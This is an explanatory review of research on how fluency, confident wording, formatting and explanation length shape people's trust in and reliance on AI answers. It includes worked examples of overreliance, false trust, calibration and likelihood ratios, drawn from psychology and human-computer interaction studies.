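# How presentation shapes human trust in AI outputs: confidence language, structure and fluency as signals of expertise

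## Trust, reliance and the cues a reader can see

People often cannot check an AI system's answer, so they judge it by visible features such as how smoothly it reads, how sure it sounds, and whether it includes headings, an explanation or a list of sources. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction call these features cues. They run experiments to test how cues change what readers believe and do, and whether cues are related to the answer's correctness.

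*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of answers about loop current in electrical engineering for graduate students to compare. One correctly says, "Loop current is the imagined current flowing around a loop." Another wrongly says that the current flows through a single component. The wrong answer could be given a heading, three polished paragraphs, a small worked circuit and no hint of doubt, while the correct one stayed a single sentence. A reader who knows circuits would still spot the mistake, but wouldn't have needed to ask. Any other reader could judge the two answers only by their presentation, which would favour the wrong one. If two neighbouring loops carry 3 and 2 amperes, both clockwise, the resistor they share carries the difference, 1 ampere. A reader who believed the wrong answer might assume the resistor carries 3 amperes and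 overestimate the heat ninefold.

### Believing an answer and acting on it

Trust is a reader's belief that an AI answer, or the system behind it, is right or dependable. Reliance is what the reader does with the answer: adopting it, acting on it or leaving it unchecked. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, likewise treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour that an observer can record. Trust and reliance often do not rise and fall together.

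The eight students whom Pal and colleagues interviewed said that they trusted teaching assistants more than chatbots but asked chatbots anyway, because a chatbot is available at two in the morning and nobody judges them for asking. Those are self-reports from a few people, but *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) recorded the behaviour itself. In its first experiment, 123 undergraduates discussed five questions, mostly on physics and probability, with an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and learned the correct answer after each conversation. For one group, the assistant argued for the wrong answer four times in a row. These participants still adopted its answer to the fifth question 61% of the time, though they later rated its reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, against 4.1 in the group whose assistant had been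 right each time. The researchers had picked a fifth question on which the participant was unsure, and estimated that around 40% would have switched by chance. The assistant was right on that question for roughly half of the participants, so the 61% measures reliance and is a poor guide to error.

How large an effect a study finds can depend on whether it measures people's impressions of an AI or their reliance on it. In *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people played a trivia game in which they saw only the opening of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose between relying on the agent and looking the answer up later. They lost points if they relied on a wrong answer. When the agent began with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!", ratings of its warmth rose by 33% on average and ratings of its competence by 8%, but reliance rose by less than 2%.

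### Two error rates that come apart

Overreliance means adopting an AI answer that is wrong, and its rate is the share of wrong answers that readers adopt. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) defines false trust as the share of wrong answers among those a reader judges correct. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of program behind ChatGPT.) Both rates count wrong answers that the reader accepted, but they divide that count by different totals.

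Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 70 of them right, and a reader accepts 63 of the right answers and 24 of the 30 wrong ones. Overreliance is 24/30, or 80%. False trust is about 28%, because 24 of the 87 accepted answers are wrong. If a better system is right 95 times in 100 and the reader still accepts 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, overreliance stays at 80%, but false trust drops to about 4.5% even though the reader is no more careful. The table scales the example up to 1,000 answers, to avoid fractions, and adds a system that is right half the time.

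| Answers that are right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overreliance | False trust | False trust if the reader accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 of 500 | 400 of 500 | 80% | 47.1% | 50% |
| 70% | 630 of 700 | 240 of 300 | 80% | 27.6% | 30% |
| 95% | 855 of 950 | 40 of 50 | 80% | 4.5% | 5% |

As the last column shows, this reader rejects wrong answers at twice the rate of right ones but still does only slightly better than one who accepts every answer.

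The acceptance rates are also realistic. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven short reasoning problems that tempt most people into a quick wrong answer. About two thirds could consult a chatbot, and hidden instructions made it argue for the right answer on some randomly chosen problems and for the tempting wrong answer on the others. Participants who consulted it followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

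A manager deciding whether staff may use a system will care about false trust, the proportion of accepted answers that will mislead somebody. Overreliance shows whether people would catch an error when one occurred, and a more accurate system does not lower it. In experiments, researchers set the system's accuracy themselves. Palod and colleagues deliberately made half of their answers wrong because they expected that, with a near-perfect system, false trust would be rare under every condition and comparisons would show nothing. The design is sound, but their false-trust rates, all above 40%, do not carry over to a product that is right 95 times in 100.

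Their results also show how the choice of rate can reverse a finding. Participants judged AI answers to hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Some saw only the answer, and others also saw an explanation arguing that it was correct. Participants accepted 58% of the wrong answers with the explanation and 54% without it, so overreliance rose. But they also accepted 74% of the right answers with the explanation and 60% without it, so false trust fell from 47% to 44%. The paper's introduction reports that such explanations raised false trust, which fits the acceptance of wrong answers but not the paper's own definition of false trust as a ratio. With about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, the four-point difference in their acceptance could easily be chance.

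Studies also differ in which cases they count. The 80% in Shaw and Nave's experiment covers only the occasions when participants chose to consult the chatbot, which they did on 53% of the problems where it was set to be wrong. Across all of those problems, participants took its wrong answer on about 42%. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answer first, then see the advice, and then may revise their answer. If a participant starts out wrong, sees advice that repeats the same mistake, and keeps that answer, the older way of counting treats the case as overreliance. A newer scheme, which ten of the studies use, excludes it because nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect.

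Readers can also decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" responses, although the advice was usually wrong. With no money at stake, participants who had the advice answered more questions than those without it and got fewer right. An experiment that lets participants only accept or reject advice would not measure this change in willingness to answer.

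Before relying on an answer, a reader may doubt it or check it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes doubt, checking and reliance. All 18 studies in its table examine reliance, six examine checking and only two examine doubt. So when reliance falls in an experiment, it is often unclear whether readers doubted the answer or simply looked something up.

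Calibration is the match between a reader's confidence and how often the answers are actually right. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. A reader who feels 70% sure of every answer from a system that is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, and their calibration error, the usual measure of mismatch, is zero. A reader who feels 60% sure of every right answer and 50% sure of every wrong one is badly calibrated but discriminates perfectly. A design change can therefore improve readers' calibration without making them any better at picking out wrong answers, and a study that measures only one of the two will miss part of this result.

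### When a cue is evidence

A reader who cannot check an answer can still learn something from a cue, if the cue turns up more often in right answers than in wrong ones. Cue validity is the name for how well a cue separates them; *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) uses the older term "ecological validity" for much the same idea. Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief on new evidence, makes it exact. In odds form it reads:

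odds of being right, given the cue = odds of being right beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the proportion of right answers that have the cue, divided by the proportion of wrong answers that have it. In the earlier system, which gets 70 answers in 100 right, the odds beforehand are 7 to 3. If 60% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones contain numbered steps, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 7 to 3. Of the 60 answers with numbered steps, 42 are right, which is again 70%. The steps may please the reader, but they should not change the reader's belief that the answer is right. If only 20% of the wrong answers had them, the ratio would be 3, the odds would rise to 7 to 1, and an answer with numbered steps would be right 87.5% of the time.

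The same arithmetic applies to the reader's own verdict. The reader in the worked example accepts 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.125. Multiplying the 7 to 3 odds that an answer is right by this ratio gives 63 to 24, the same numbers that gave a false trust of 28%. The ratio was about 1.16 for the participants who consulted Shaw and Nave's chatbot, so their acceptance of an answer was only weak evidence that it was right.

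People still respond to uninformative cues. In the trivia game, Zhou and colleagues added a greeting at random to the replies of an otherwise identical agent, so the greeting had a likelihood ratio of 1, yet reliance rose slightly. According to *Trust in AI* (2024), users can judge a system's quality from a cue only if the cue is relevant to performance and available, and if they detect it and interpret it correctly. Polish is always available and easy to notice, but it may not be relevant to performance. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) also asks designers to establish relevance before they show users a cue of trustworthiness.

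Polish was once relevant to trust because it helped readers tell experts from novices. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) gives the example of reading about high-energy physics. If an author writes like a physicist, that is some reason to believe what the author writes, because most people who pick up the idiom of a subject do so while learning the subject. Economists make a related argument, called costly signalling, about marks that are hard to fake. In an invented example, an online forum has 100 posts, half by experts, who are right 90% of the time, and half by novices, who are right 30% of the time. Experts use the proper idiom in 80% of their posts and novices in 20%, and whether a given author uses it in a post is unrelated to whether that post is right. Fifty posts then have the idiom, 40 by experts and 10 by novices, and 39 of the 50 are right. That is 78%, against 60% for the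 forum as a whole. The idiom is informative here only because experts use it more often than novices, so it would not help a reader judge posts by experts alone.

When every answer comes from the same chatbot, a reader can't use the quality of the prose to tell expert authors from inexpert ones. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program whose developers have adjusted a vast number of internal settings until it predicts text well. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer ends. Developers also train the model on people's judgements of its answers, which changes both its tone and its accuracy. Many recent models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, in the same way before they answer. Nothing in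 this process makes the prose clumsier when the content is wrong. The model's probabilities may hold some information about which answers are likely to be right, but the reader sees only the words.

A wrong definition of a loop current can therefore be written in the same textbook style as a correct one. Blanchard and colleagues likewise observe that hallucinated answers, which are plausible but do not fit the facts or the source, can be as fluent, confident and coherent as correct answers. Magnus goes further, arguing that a chatbot has a model of discourse but none of the world, and so produces sentences without regard to whether they are true. This claim is harder to defend, and Magnus himself discusses a case that challenges it. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model only on records of Othello games and found a representation of the board inside it. Magnus replies that any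 such representation in a chatbot would be only a small part of its model of all discourse. Whether or not he is right, a model could represent circuits very well, answer 95 questions in 100 correctly, and write its five wrong answers in the same style as the rest.

A likelihood ratio of exactly 1 is a limiting case. A given model might write longer answers or hedge more when it is wrong, and a reader who knew this could use length or hedging to help judge its answers. Polish can also still help a reader tell a strong model from a weak one when reading outputs from both. Only measurement can establish how informative a particular cue is, and for which systems.

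Readers also judge a source by testing it on a familiar topic or by tracking how often it is right, but both methods can fail with AI. Testing a human expert on a familiar topic works because it would be an odd coincidence if the expert's knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's did. When Magnus tried this with ChatGPT, it could give a pretty good account of inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, but its account of a closely related, obscure thesis was flatly wrong. A track record is a valid cue, but only readers who later learn the right answers can see it. Jones and colleagues compared assistants that had been consistently right with assistants that had been consistently wrong. Participants who learned the correct answers as they went along adopted advice from the right assistants 67% of the time and from the wrong ones 21% of the time. When the researchers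 withheld the correct answers, participants adopted advice from the right assistants 38% of the time and from the wrong ones 48% of the time.

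## Why fluent writing is taken for knowledge

Readers who don't know a source's track record still notice how easy its answer is to read. Psychologists call this feeling of ease processing fluency. It differs from fluent prose, because a florid paragraph can be good English but hard to read, while a plain note in a clear typeface takes almost no effort. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists several sources of ease that are unrelated to what a text claims. They include the contrast between print and page, the typeface, and, for speech, a clear recording or a familiar accent.

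According to Schwarz (2018) in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, people judge whether a claim is true by considering whether it fits with what they already know, whether it is plausible and internally consistent, whether evidence supports it, whether other people accept it and whether its source is credible. Checking these things takes effort. But a claim that fits what a reader knows, or that many people repeat, also tends to be easier to read, so readers can rely on the feeling of ease, a weaker guide to truth, instead of checking.

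### From an easy read to a judgement of truth

The usual account has four steps. Something makes a text easy to process. The reader feels the ease but doesn't notice its source. The reader then attributes the ease to the content. Finally, instead of judging whether the claim is true, which is hard, the reader judges how easy it was to process. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick named this last step attribute substitution.

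Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested the account with coloured text. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. Participants judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often. Reber and Schwarz concluded that anything that makes a statement easier to process is likely to make it seem truer.

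Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and psychologists have studied its effect on belief for longer. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, describe the classic experiment, which Hasher and colleagues published in 1977. Participants heard forty statements, some true (lithium is the lightest of all metals) and some false (the People's Republic of China was founded in 1947), and rated each from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). In a later session they heard twenty of the statements again, along with twenty new ones, and rated the repeated ones as more likely to be true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

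Repetition can make a statement seem truer even when people don't recognise it, so the cause can't be only that they remember hearing the claim and reasonably count that in its favour. In an experiment published in 1992, Begg and colleagues told participants that everything in a man's voice was true and everything in a woman's voice was false, or the other way round. Participants later judged statements from the "false" voice true more often than statements they had never heard. Apparently they had forgotten who said what, but the statements still felt familiar.

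People seem to learn the link between ease of reading and truth, because experimenters can reverse it. Unkelbach (2007) first showed participants statements that they knew to be true or false, such as "A day has 24 h." For some participants, all the legible statements were true and the faint ones false, and for others it was the reverse. Everyone then judged obscure claims that they knew nothing about. Participants who had seen legible falsehoods took ease as a sign that a claim was false. They did so even when the training had varied only contrast and the ease later came from repetition, which suggests that readers feel a general ease and cannot tell its sources apart.

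### Long words and the writer's intelligence

Readers judge authors in much the same way. Oppenheimer (2006) polled 110 Stanford undergraduates for *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, and 86.4% admitted to having made an essay's language more complicated so that it would sound more valid or intelligent. His five experiments suggest that this backfires.

For the first, he took excerpts from six personal statements for graduate study in English and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. A milder version replaced only every third such word. Each of 71 students read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence, which together gave a score from −7 to 7. The originals averaged 0.67, the milder versions −0.17 and those with every such word replaced −2.1.

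Swapping in words from a thesaurus often changes the meaning slightly, so the essays with longer words may just have been worse essays. Oppenheimer therefore tried the reverse, mechanically replacing long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with shorter ones. 85 students rated the author of the simplified text as more intelligent, at 4.80 on a seven-point scale against 4.26. He also gave 39 students one of two published translations of the same paragraph by Descartes. The simpler translation made the author seem more intelligent, both to students who knew that the author was Descartes (6.5 against 5.6) and to students who didn't (4.7 against 4.0). Knowing that Descartes was the author raised the ratings about twice as much as the simpler translation did.

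In the last two experiments, Oppenheimer kept the wording the same and changed only how the text looked. Fifty-one students read an essay in either a normal typeface or a cramped italic one, and those who read the italic version rated the author about half a point less intelligent. He then printed an essay with low toner, which left the text faint and streaky, but readers rated its author a full point higher than readers of the clean copy did. He explains this as overcorrection. Readers can easily see why a streaky page is hard to read, so they stop blaming the author for the difficulty and end up rating the author too highly.

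If that is right, people who know that a chatbot writes smoothly on every subject can easily explain why its text is easy to read, and they should discount that ease. It is hard to predict whether they will. In the typeface experiment, the few students Oppenheimer interviewed afterwards knew that the experimenter had chosen the font, yet readers still rated the author lower.

The statistical evidence for the effect is weaker than Oppenheimer's description of it as "extremely robust" suggests. For the first experiment, the paper reports a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the wording had no effect) below 0.05. The accompanying F statistic corresponds to about 0.09, although the simple correlation between complexity and ratings is significant at the usual threshold. For the translation, dissertation and typeface experiments, the two-sided p-values are about 0.06,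 0.05 and 0.10. Together, four results in the same direction are stronger evidence than any one alone and make the direction of the effect fairly credible, but they provide little information about its size. Oppenheimer also tested whether felt difficulty explained the lower ratings, and it did so reliably only in the first experiment.

Oppenheimer's readers may even have been penalising a mark of ability. He cites earlier work by Pennebaker and King, who found that students who used more long words in class assignments had higher SAT scores and exam grades. Long words chosen for show presumably don't indicate ability in the way that long words that come naturally do, but a reader who finds the page tiring cannot tell the two apart. Oppenheimer expects specialists to react differently, since they read their field's jargon with ease and may take its absence as a sign that the writer is an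 outsider.

### How large the effects are

Many laboratories have replicated the illusory truth effect. Dechêne and colleagues estimated its size at d = 0.49 in a meta-analysis of 70 studies, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual judgements. The effect of colour in Reber and Schwarz's experiment was much smaller, at d = 0.13. If judgements follow a bell curve, a repeated statement picked at random would be rated truer than a new one about 64% of the time, and a legible statement would be rated truer than a faint one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

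These experiments mostly use claims that people are unsure about. In one that Reber and Unkelbach cite, 71 students judged 120 difficult statements, half of which they had seen half an hour earlier. The students called the repeated statements true 58.7% of the time, and whether a statement was actually true did not affect their answers.

Readers who know a claim is false are harder to persuade, though repetition can still have some effect on them. In a preregistered experiment, participants read blatantly false claims, such as that elephants run faster than cheetahs, and rated their truth on a 100-point scale. Five earlier repetitions raised the ratings, but the ratings stayed below the midpoint. About half of the participants showed no effect or the opposite effect.

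Fluent writing also seems truer when its ease is unexpected. Hansen and colleagues found in 2008 that fluency most affected how true a statement seemed when an easy statement followed a series of moderately easy ones. A chatbot's easy-to-read explanation of quantum mechanics may benefit from the same effect, because readers expect the subject to be hard.

### When ease is good evidence

Reber and Unkelbach argue that relying on ease is still justified as long as most of the statements a person meets are true. They assume that repetition makes a statement equally fluent whether it is true or false. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so by Bayes' rule the probability that a fluent statement is true equals the share of true statements among those the person has met.

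The algebra is correct, but the argument only justifies being trusting when most statements are true. It doesn't help people find the false ones. In Reber and Unkelbach's example, 90% of fluent statements are true and a person calls 60% of them true. Of 100 fluent statements, that person correctly accepts 54 and correctly rejects 4, for a total of 58 correct judgments, while someone who believed every statement would get 90 right.

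Reber and Unkelbach offer two reasons why true statements might be more fluent than false ones. There is one correct figure for the Great Pyramid's present height and endless wrong ones, so people should come across the correct figure more often than any particular wrong one. True statements also fit together, and people process coherent material more easily. A later experiment provides some support for a difference in fluency, as participants found statements they knew to be true easier to read than statements they knew to be false.

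Neither reason is likely to help the reader of a chatbot's answer, since a chatbot can give the same wrong height for the pyramid fluently through five paragraphs. Facts that people repeat often are presumably easier for a model to get right, which raises its overall accuracy. But a reader who has never seen the pyramid's height will find a sentence that gives it as 138 metres just as easy to read as one that gives it as 123.

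### Higher ratings and hidden errors

People who worry about fluent AI answers often confuse the claim that fluency makes readers rate any answer more highly, right or wrong, with the claim that it hides errors, making readers worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Signal detection theory, a standard model of judgement in psychology, distinguishes two effects fluency could have. Each answer gives the reader some impression of correctness, and the reader accepts the answer if that impression clears a threshold. If fluency lowers the threshold, the reader accepts more answers, both right and wrong. If fluency hides errors, right and wrong answers make more similar impressions. The table gives invented figures for a system that answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right.

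| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overreliance | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 490 of 700 | 90 of 300 | 30% | 15.5% |
| Polished wording that lowers the threshold | 595 of 700 | 147 of 300 | 49% | 19.8% |
| Polished wording that also hides errors | 595 of 700 | 240 of 300 | 80% | 28.7% |

With plain wording, readers' average impressions of right and wrong answers differ by about one standard deviation. That gap stays the same if polish only lowers readers' threshold for accepting an answer, but it shrinks to about a fifth of a standard deviation if polish hides errors. Readers accept more wrong answers in both cases, so an experiment that used only wrong answers could not distinguish the two. Researchers need right and wrong answers, each in a polished and a plain version.

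In 2026, communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands tested each combination of fluent or curt language and accurate or hallucinated content in chats about *The Lord of the Rings*. Their readers had all passed a quiz on the subject. According to the university's research news page *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated the eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as the curt system that gave correct answers.

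The university attributes the equal ratings to the language, which would mean that eloquence raised the chatbot's rating about as much as its errors lowered it. This supports the claim that fluency raises ratings, and it is striking because the readers knew the subject. They may still have noticed the mistakes. If errors lower a chatbot's rating by one point and eloquence raises it by one, readers could notice every error, mark the chatbot down for each, and still give the two systems the same score. To show that fluency hides errors, the mistakes would have to lower the eloquent chatbot's rating less than the curt one's.

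It is also unclear whether processing fluency in the strict sense was the cause. A curt answer may well be easier to read because it is short, but it can seem unhelpful or rude. Manner affects trust in its own right. In a Penn State experiment described in Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you*, people trusted a chatty health assistant more than a flat one, even when it gave them false information. Clearer prose does not always earn more trust. In an experiment comparing a language model's texts with human-written ones, readers found the model's texts clearer and more engaging but no more competent or trustworthy.

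### Patients and doctors

Medical answers are a harder case, because few patients could pass a medical equivalent of the Tolkien quiz. *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (NEJM AI, 2025) reports how 300 people evaluated answers to medical questions. Doctors on an online health platform had written some of the answers, and a language model had written the rest. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. Participants could not effectively tell the model's answers from the doctors'. They rated the model's accurate answers as significantly more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and rated its inaccurate answers about the same as the doctors'.

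Accuracy seems to have made some difference, because the model's good answers did better than the doctors' answers and its bad ones only matched them. It is still alarming for patients that the bad answers did as well as the doctors'. The experiment cannot show how much of that was due to fluency, because the researchers compared the answers as the doctors and the model had written them. A doctor replying to strangers online may write two hurried lines where a model writes four tidy paragraphs, and the answers would then differ in length, tone and completeness as well as fluency.

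Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Between Knowledge and Care*, studied 21 patients in northern China who had type 2 diabetes and had already used AI to ask about it. On ten-point scales, the patients rated AI's convenience at 9.05 and their general satisfaction at 8.14, but its psychological support at only 5.10 and its fit to their own circumstances at 5.62. The researchers drew up test questions from 784 that the patients recalled asking, and seven endocrinologists scored four AI systems' answers for accuracy, safety, clarity, completeness and practical guidance. The systems did well on facts and lifestyle advice, but consistently worse on reasoning about medication and on emotional support.

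Chen and colleagues use the term "fluency illusion" for polished language that conveys medical authority the content doesn't support. The patients' ratings partly fit this idea. Patients and physicians both found the emotional support poor, and a patient needs no training to recognise a robotic reply to a frightened question. But the patients asked about doses and drug effects without realising that their other illnesses or medicines could change the answer, so they were in a poor position to notice when an answer didn't account for them.

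However, the patients rated AI in general, from memory, while the physicians scored particular answers. The study therefore does not show any patient believing an answer that a physician rejected, and the fluency illusion remains an interpretation of the overall pattern. The patients were not especially credulous, either. One told the researchers that if the AI and the doctor disagreed, "I will always follow the doctor." This rule is sensible, but it protects patients only when a doctor also answers the question.

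### Assessors under load

Even people asked to find faults in an answer can end up judging its form. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had evaluators assess answers from several anonymised language models over three rounds of tasks drawn from several disciplines. The evaluators were supposed to judge correctness, relevance, bias, consistency and groundedness (whether the answer rests on real sources) separately. They often failed to keep these apart, and form and fluency shaped their overall impression. This looks like attribute substitution, with the easy question of how well an answer reads replacing all five harder ones.

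As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and judged wrong but well-formed answers credible. This may be partly because checking a dense answer takes far longer than checking a simple one, while noticing that an answer is well organised takes a few seconds in either case.

The design allows other explanations, because Oliveira and colleagues deliberately changed the scoring method along with the tasks, from rating scales to checklists. The evaluators may also have grown tired. They missed errors in well-written text, but they never saw the same errors in clumsy prose, so the study doesn't show that worse writing would have helped them notice the errors.

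Researchers who use language models to simulate people face a similar problem. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026), a review of 74 studies of social simulation, warns against treating believable dialogue as proof that a simulated person makes decisions as a real one would. It cites a version of the Turing test in which judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. A modeller can quickly tell whether a simulated voter sounds real, but needs data on real voters to check whether it would change its vote for the same reasons they do.

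## The confidence readers assume when none is stated

When a chatbot answers "Canberra" to a question about Australia's capital, it gives no sign of how sure it is, but most readers will assume that it is sure. This is a sensible assumption about people, because someone who is guessing usually says "I think it's Canberra", hesitates, or sounds doubtful. But a chatbot's text has no tone of voice, and the wait before it appears may depend on how busy the servers are. A reader who treats it like a person's answer may think the model is far more certain than its own probabilities support.

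Researchers measure this assumed confidence with different questions. Some ask readers how likely an answer is to be right. Others ask how confident the answerer seemed, or how confident readers are in their own answer after seeing the AI's. The results can differ because a reader may think the answerer is certain but know the answer is wrong.

### Putting numbers on confidence

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort answers into bins by the confidence that readers gave them, such as 50–60% or 80–90%. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that were right, and then average the differences, giving fuller bins more weight:

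ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |conf_m − acc_m|

Here N is the number of answers, n_m is the number in bin m, conf_m is the reader's average confidence in those answers, and acc_m is the share of them that are right. Suppose a reader is 90% sure of 60 answers, of which 42 are right, and 60% sure of 40 others, of which 20 are right. Accuracy is 70% in the 90% bin and 50% in the 60% bin, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.16. ECE doesn't show the direction of each difference, so a reader who was too doubtful could get the same score.

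To measure discrimination, researchers pair every right answer with every wrong one and calculate the share of pairs in which the right answer got the higher confidence, usually counting a tie as half. This share, the area under the curve (AUC), is 0.5 for a reader who is guessing and 1 for a reader who always ranks the right answer higher. The reader in the example scores 0.60.

### What readers made of default answers

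*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used these measures to compare readers with the models whose answers they read. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probability that a model gave to its chosen option as its confidence. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true". They call the difference in calibration between readers and model the calibration gap, and the difference in discrimination the discrimination gap.

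In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each read a model's answers and default explanations for 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They never saw the model's own probabilities. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers high-school to professional exams, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All three models are much weaker than current ones.

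In a second experiment, 179 other people read explanations that the models had been prompted to word as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The researchers assigned these wordings without regard to the model's confidence. They then kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording happened to match that confidence, which simulated a chatbot that expresses uncertainty accurately.

| | ECE: model | ECE: readers, default | ECE: readers, matched wording | AUC: model | AUC: readers, default | AUC: readers, matched wording |
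|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o (small), trivia | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, readers could tell right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, although the models' probabilities separated them fairly well. The calibration gap is less consistent, at about 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2 but only 0.02 for the trivia questions, where the model was itself poorly calibrated because its probabilities were too low.

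The choice of questions may also have made some readers look more overconfident than they are in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions evenly across levels of model confidence, so many were hard. The small version of GPT-4o got 85% of a larger trivia sample right but only 63% of the questions in the experiment, so a reader who expected its normal accuracy would have seemed overconfident. This cannot explain the result for PaLM 2, which was right about half the time on both the full question set and the selected questions.

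How the researchers obtained the explanations probably matters too. They gave each model its chosen answer and asked it to explain that answer. A model that had put only 46% on option C would therefore still argue for C, and the reader wouldn't see that it had put 54% on the other options.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence narrowed both gaps, except for the calibration gap for trivia, where readers ended up better calibrated than the model. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give good scores on the same data. For GPT-3.5, though, the average over all the cut-offs they tried (ECE 0.203, AUC 0.649) was still better than the default.

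Asking a model to sound unsure can also change its answer. In one example, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. When asked to explain briefly why it was not sure, it ended by giving a different option as the correct answer. In a further experiment with 81 people, Steyvers and colleagues checked whether their results held for another way of wording doubt. They had GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrite their default explanations in a more or less confident tone. Readers' AUC was again higher than with the default explanations, at 0.68 and 0.69.

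Matched wording improved participants' judgements of the AI but not the accuracy of their own answers, because a reader who is warned that an answer is doubtful still doesn't know which other answer is right. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer, and they chose the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

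The second experiment also varied length. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest version was a single sentence of about nine words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." Readers were more confident in long explanations than in short ones, and least confident in the single sentence. The Bayes factor for long versus short explanations was 25, meaning the data were 25 times more likely if length affected confidence than if it did not.

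The longer explanations did not help readers spot errors. Readers' average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence, a difference that could be due to chance. People who rate chatbot answers also tend to prefer longer ones, so a chatbot trained on their ratings may learn to write in a way that raises readers' confidence without making errors easier to spot.

### People expect machines to be sure

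People assume a machine is more confident than a person, even when they have no text to read. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) had participants watch an agent choose which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, participants rated how confident the agent had seemed, from 0 to 100. The researchers described the agent as another person in some blocks and as a robot in others, but generated its choices and response times the same way in both.

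In the first of seven experiments, 113 participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46. The gap was 12 points when both agents responded at machine-like speed, and 9 points when the researchers removed the pictures and called the machine a "computer algorithm". It fell to 4 points when the agents judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. There was no overall gap when they judged which emotion a face showed.

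Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people credit machines with confidence on tasks they expect machines to do well. They showed 57 people two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Participants then rated both algorithms' confidence on new trials, in which the two were equally accurate. They rated the algorithm with the better record 59 and the other 55. Beliefs about accuracy therefore affect perceived confidence, though this 4-point difference is smaller than most of the gaps in perceived confidence between machine and person. Those gaps also shrank as participants watched more of the choices, which is consistent with people revising a prior belief.

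In another experiment, participants made a choice and then saw an agent's choice as advice. When the two differed, participants switched 29.5% of the time, and Colombatto and Fleming report that they switched more often for the algorithm than for the person. This result deserves less weight than the ratings. On the scale that the paper's statistical model uses, the reported averages correspond to switching rates of 87% and 61%, which are both too high to give an overall rate of 29.5%.

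None of the agents was a chatbot, and Colombatto and Fleming planned the first five experiments between December 2022 and April 2023, when most people had little experience of chatbots and their mistakes. People who have since caught a chatbot inventing a fact may assume less confidence.

### Fast answers and slow answers

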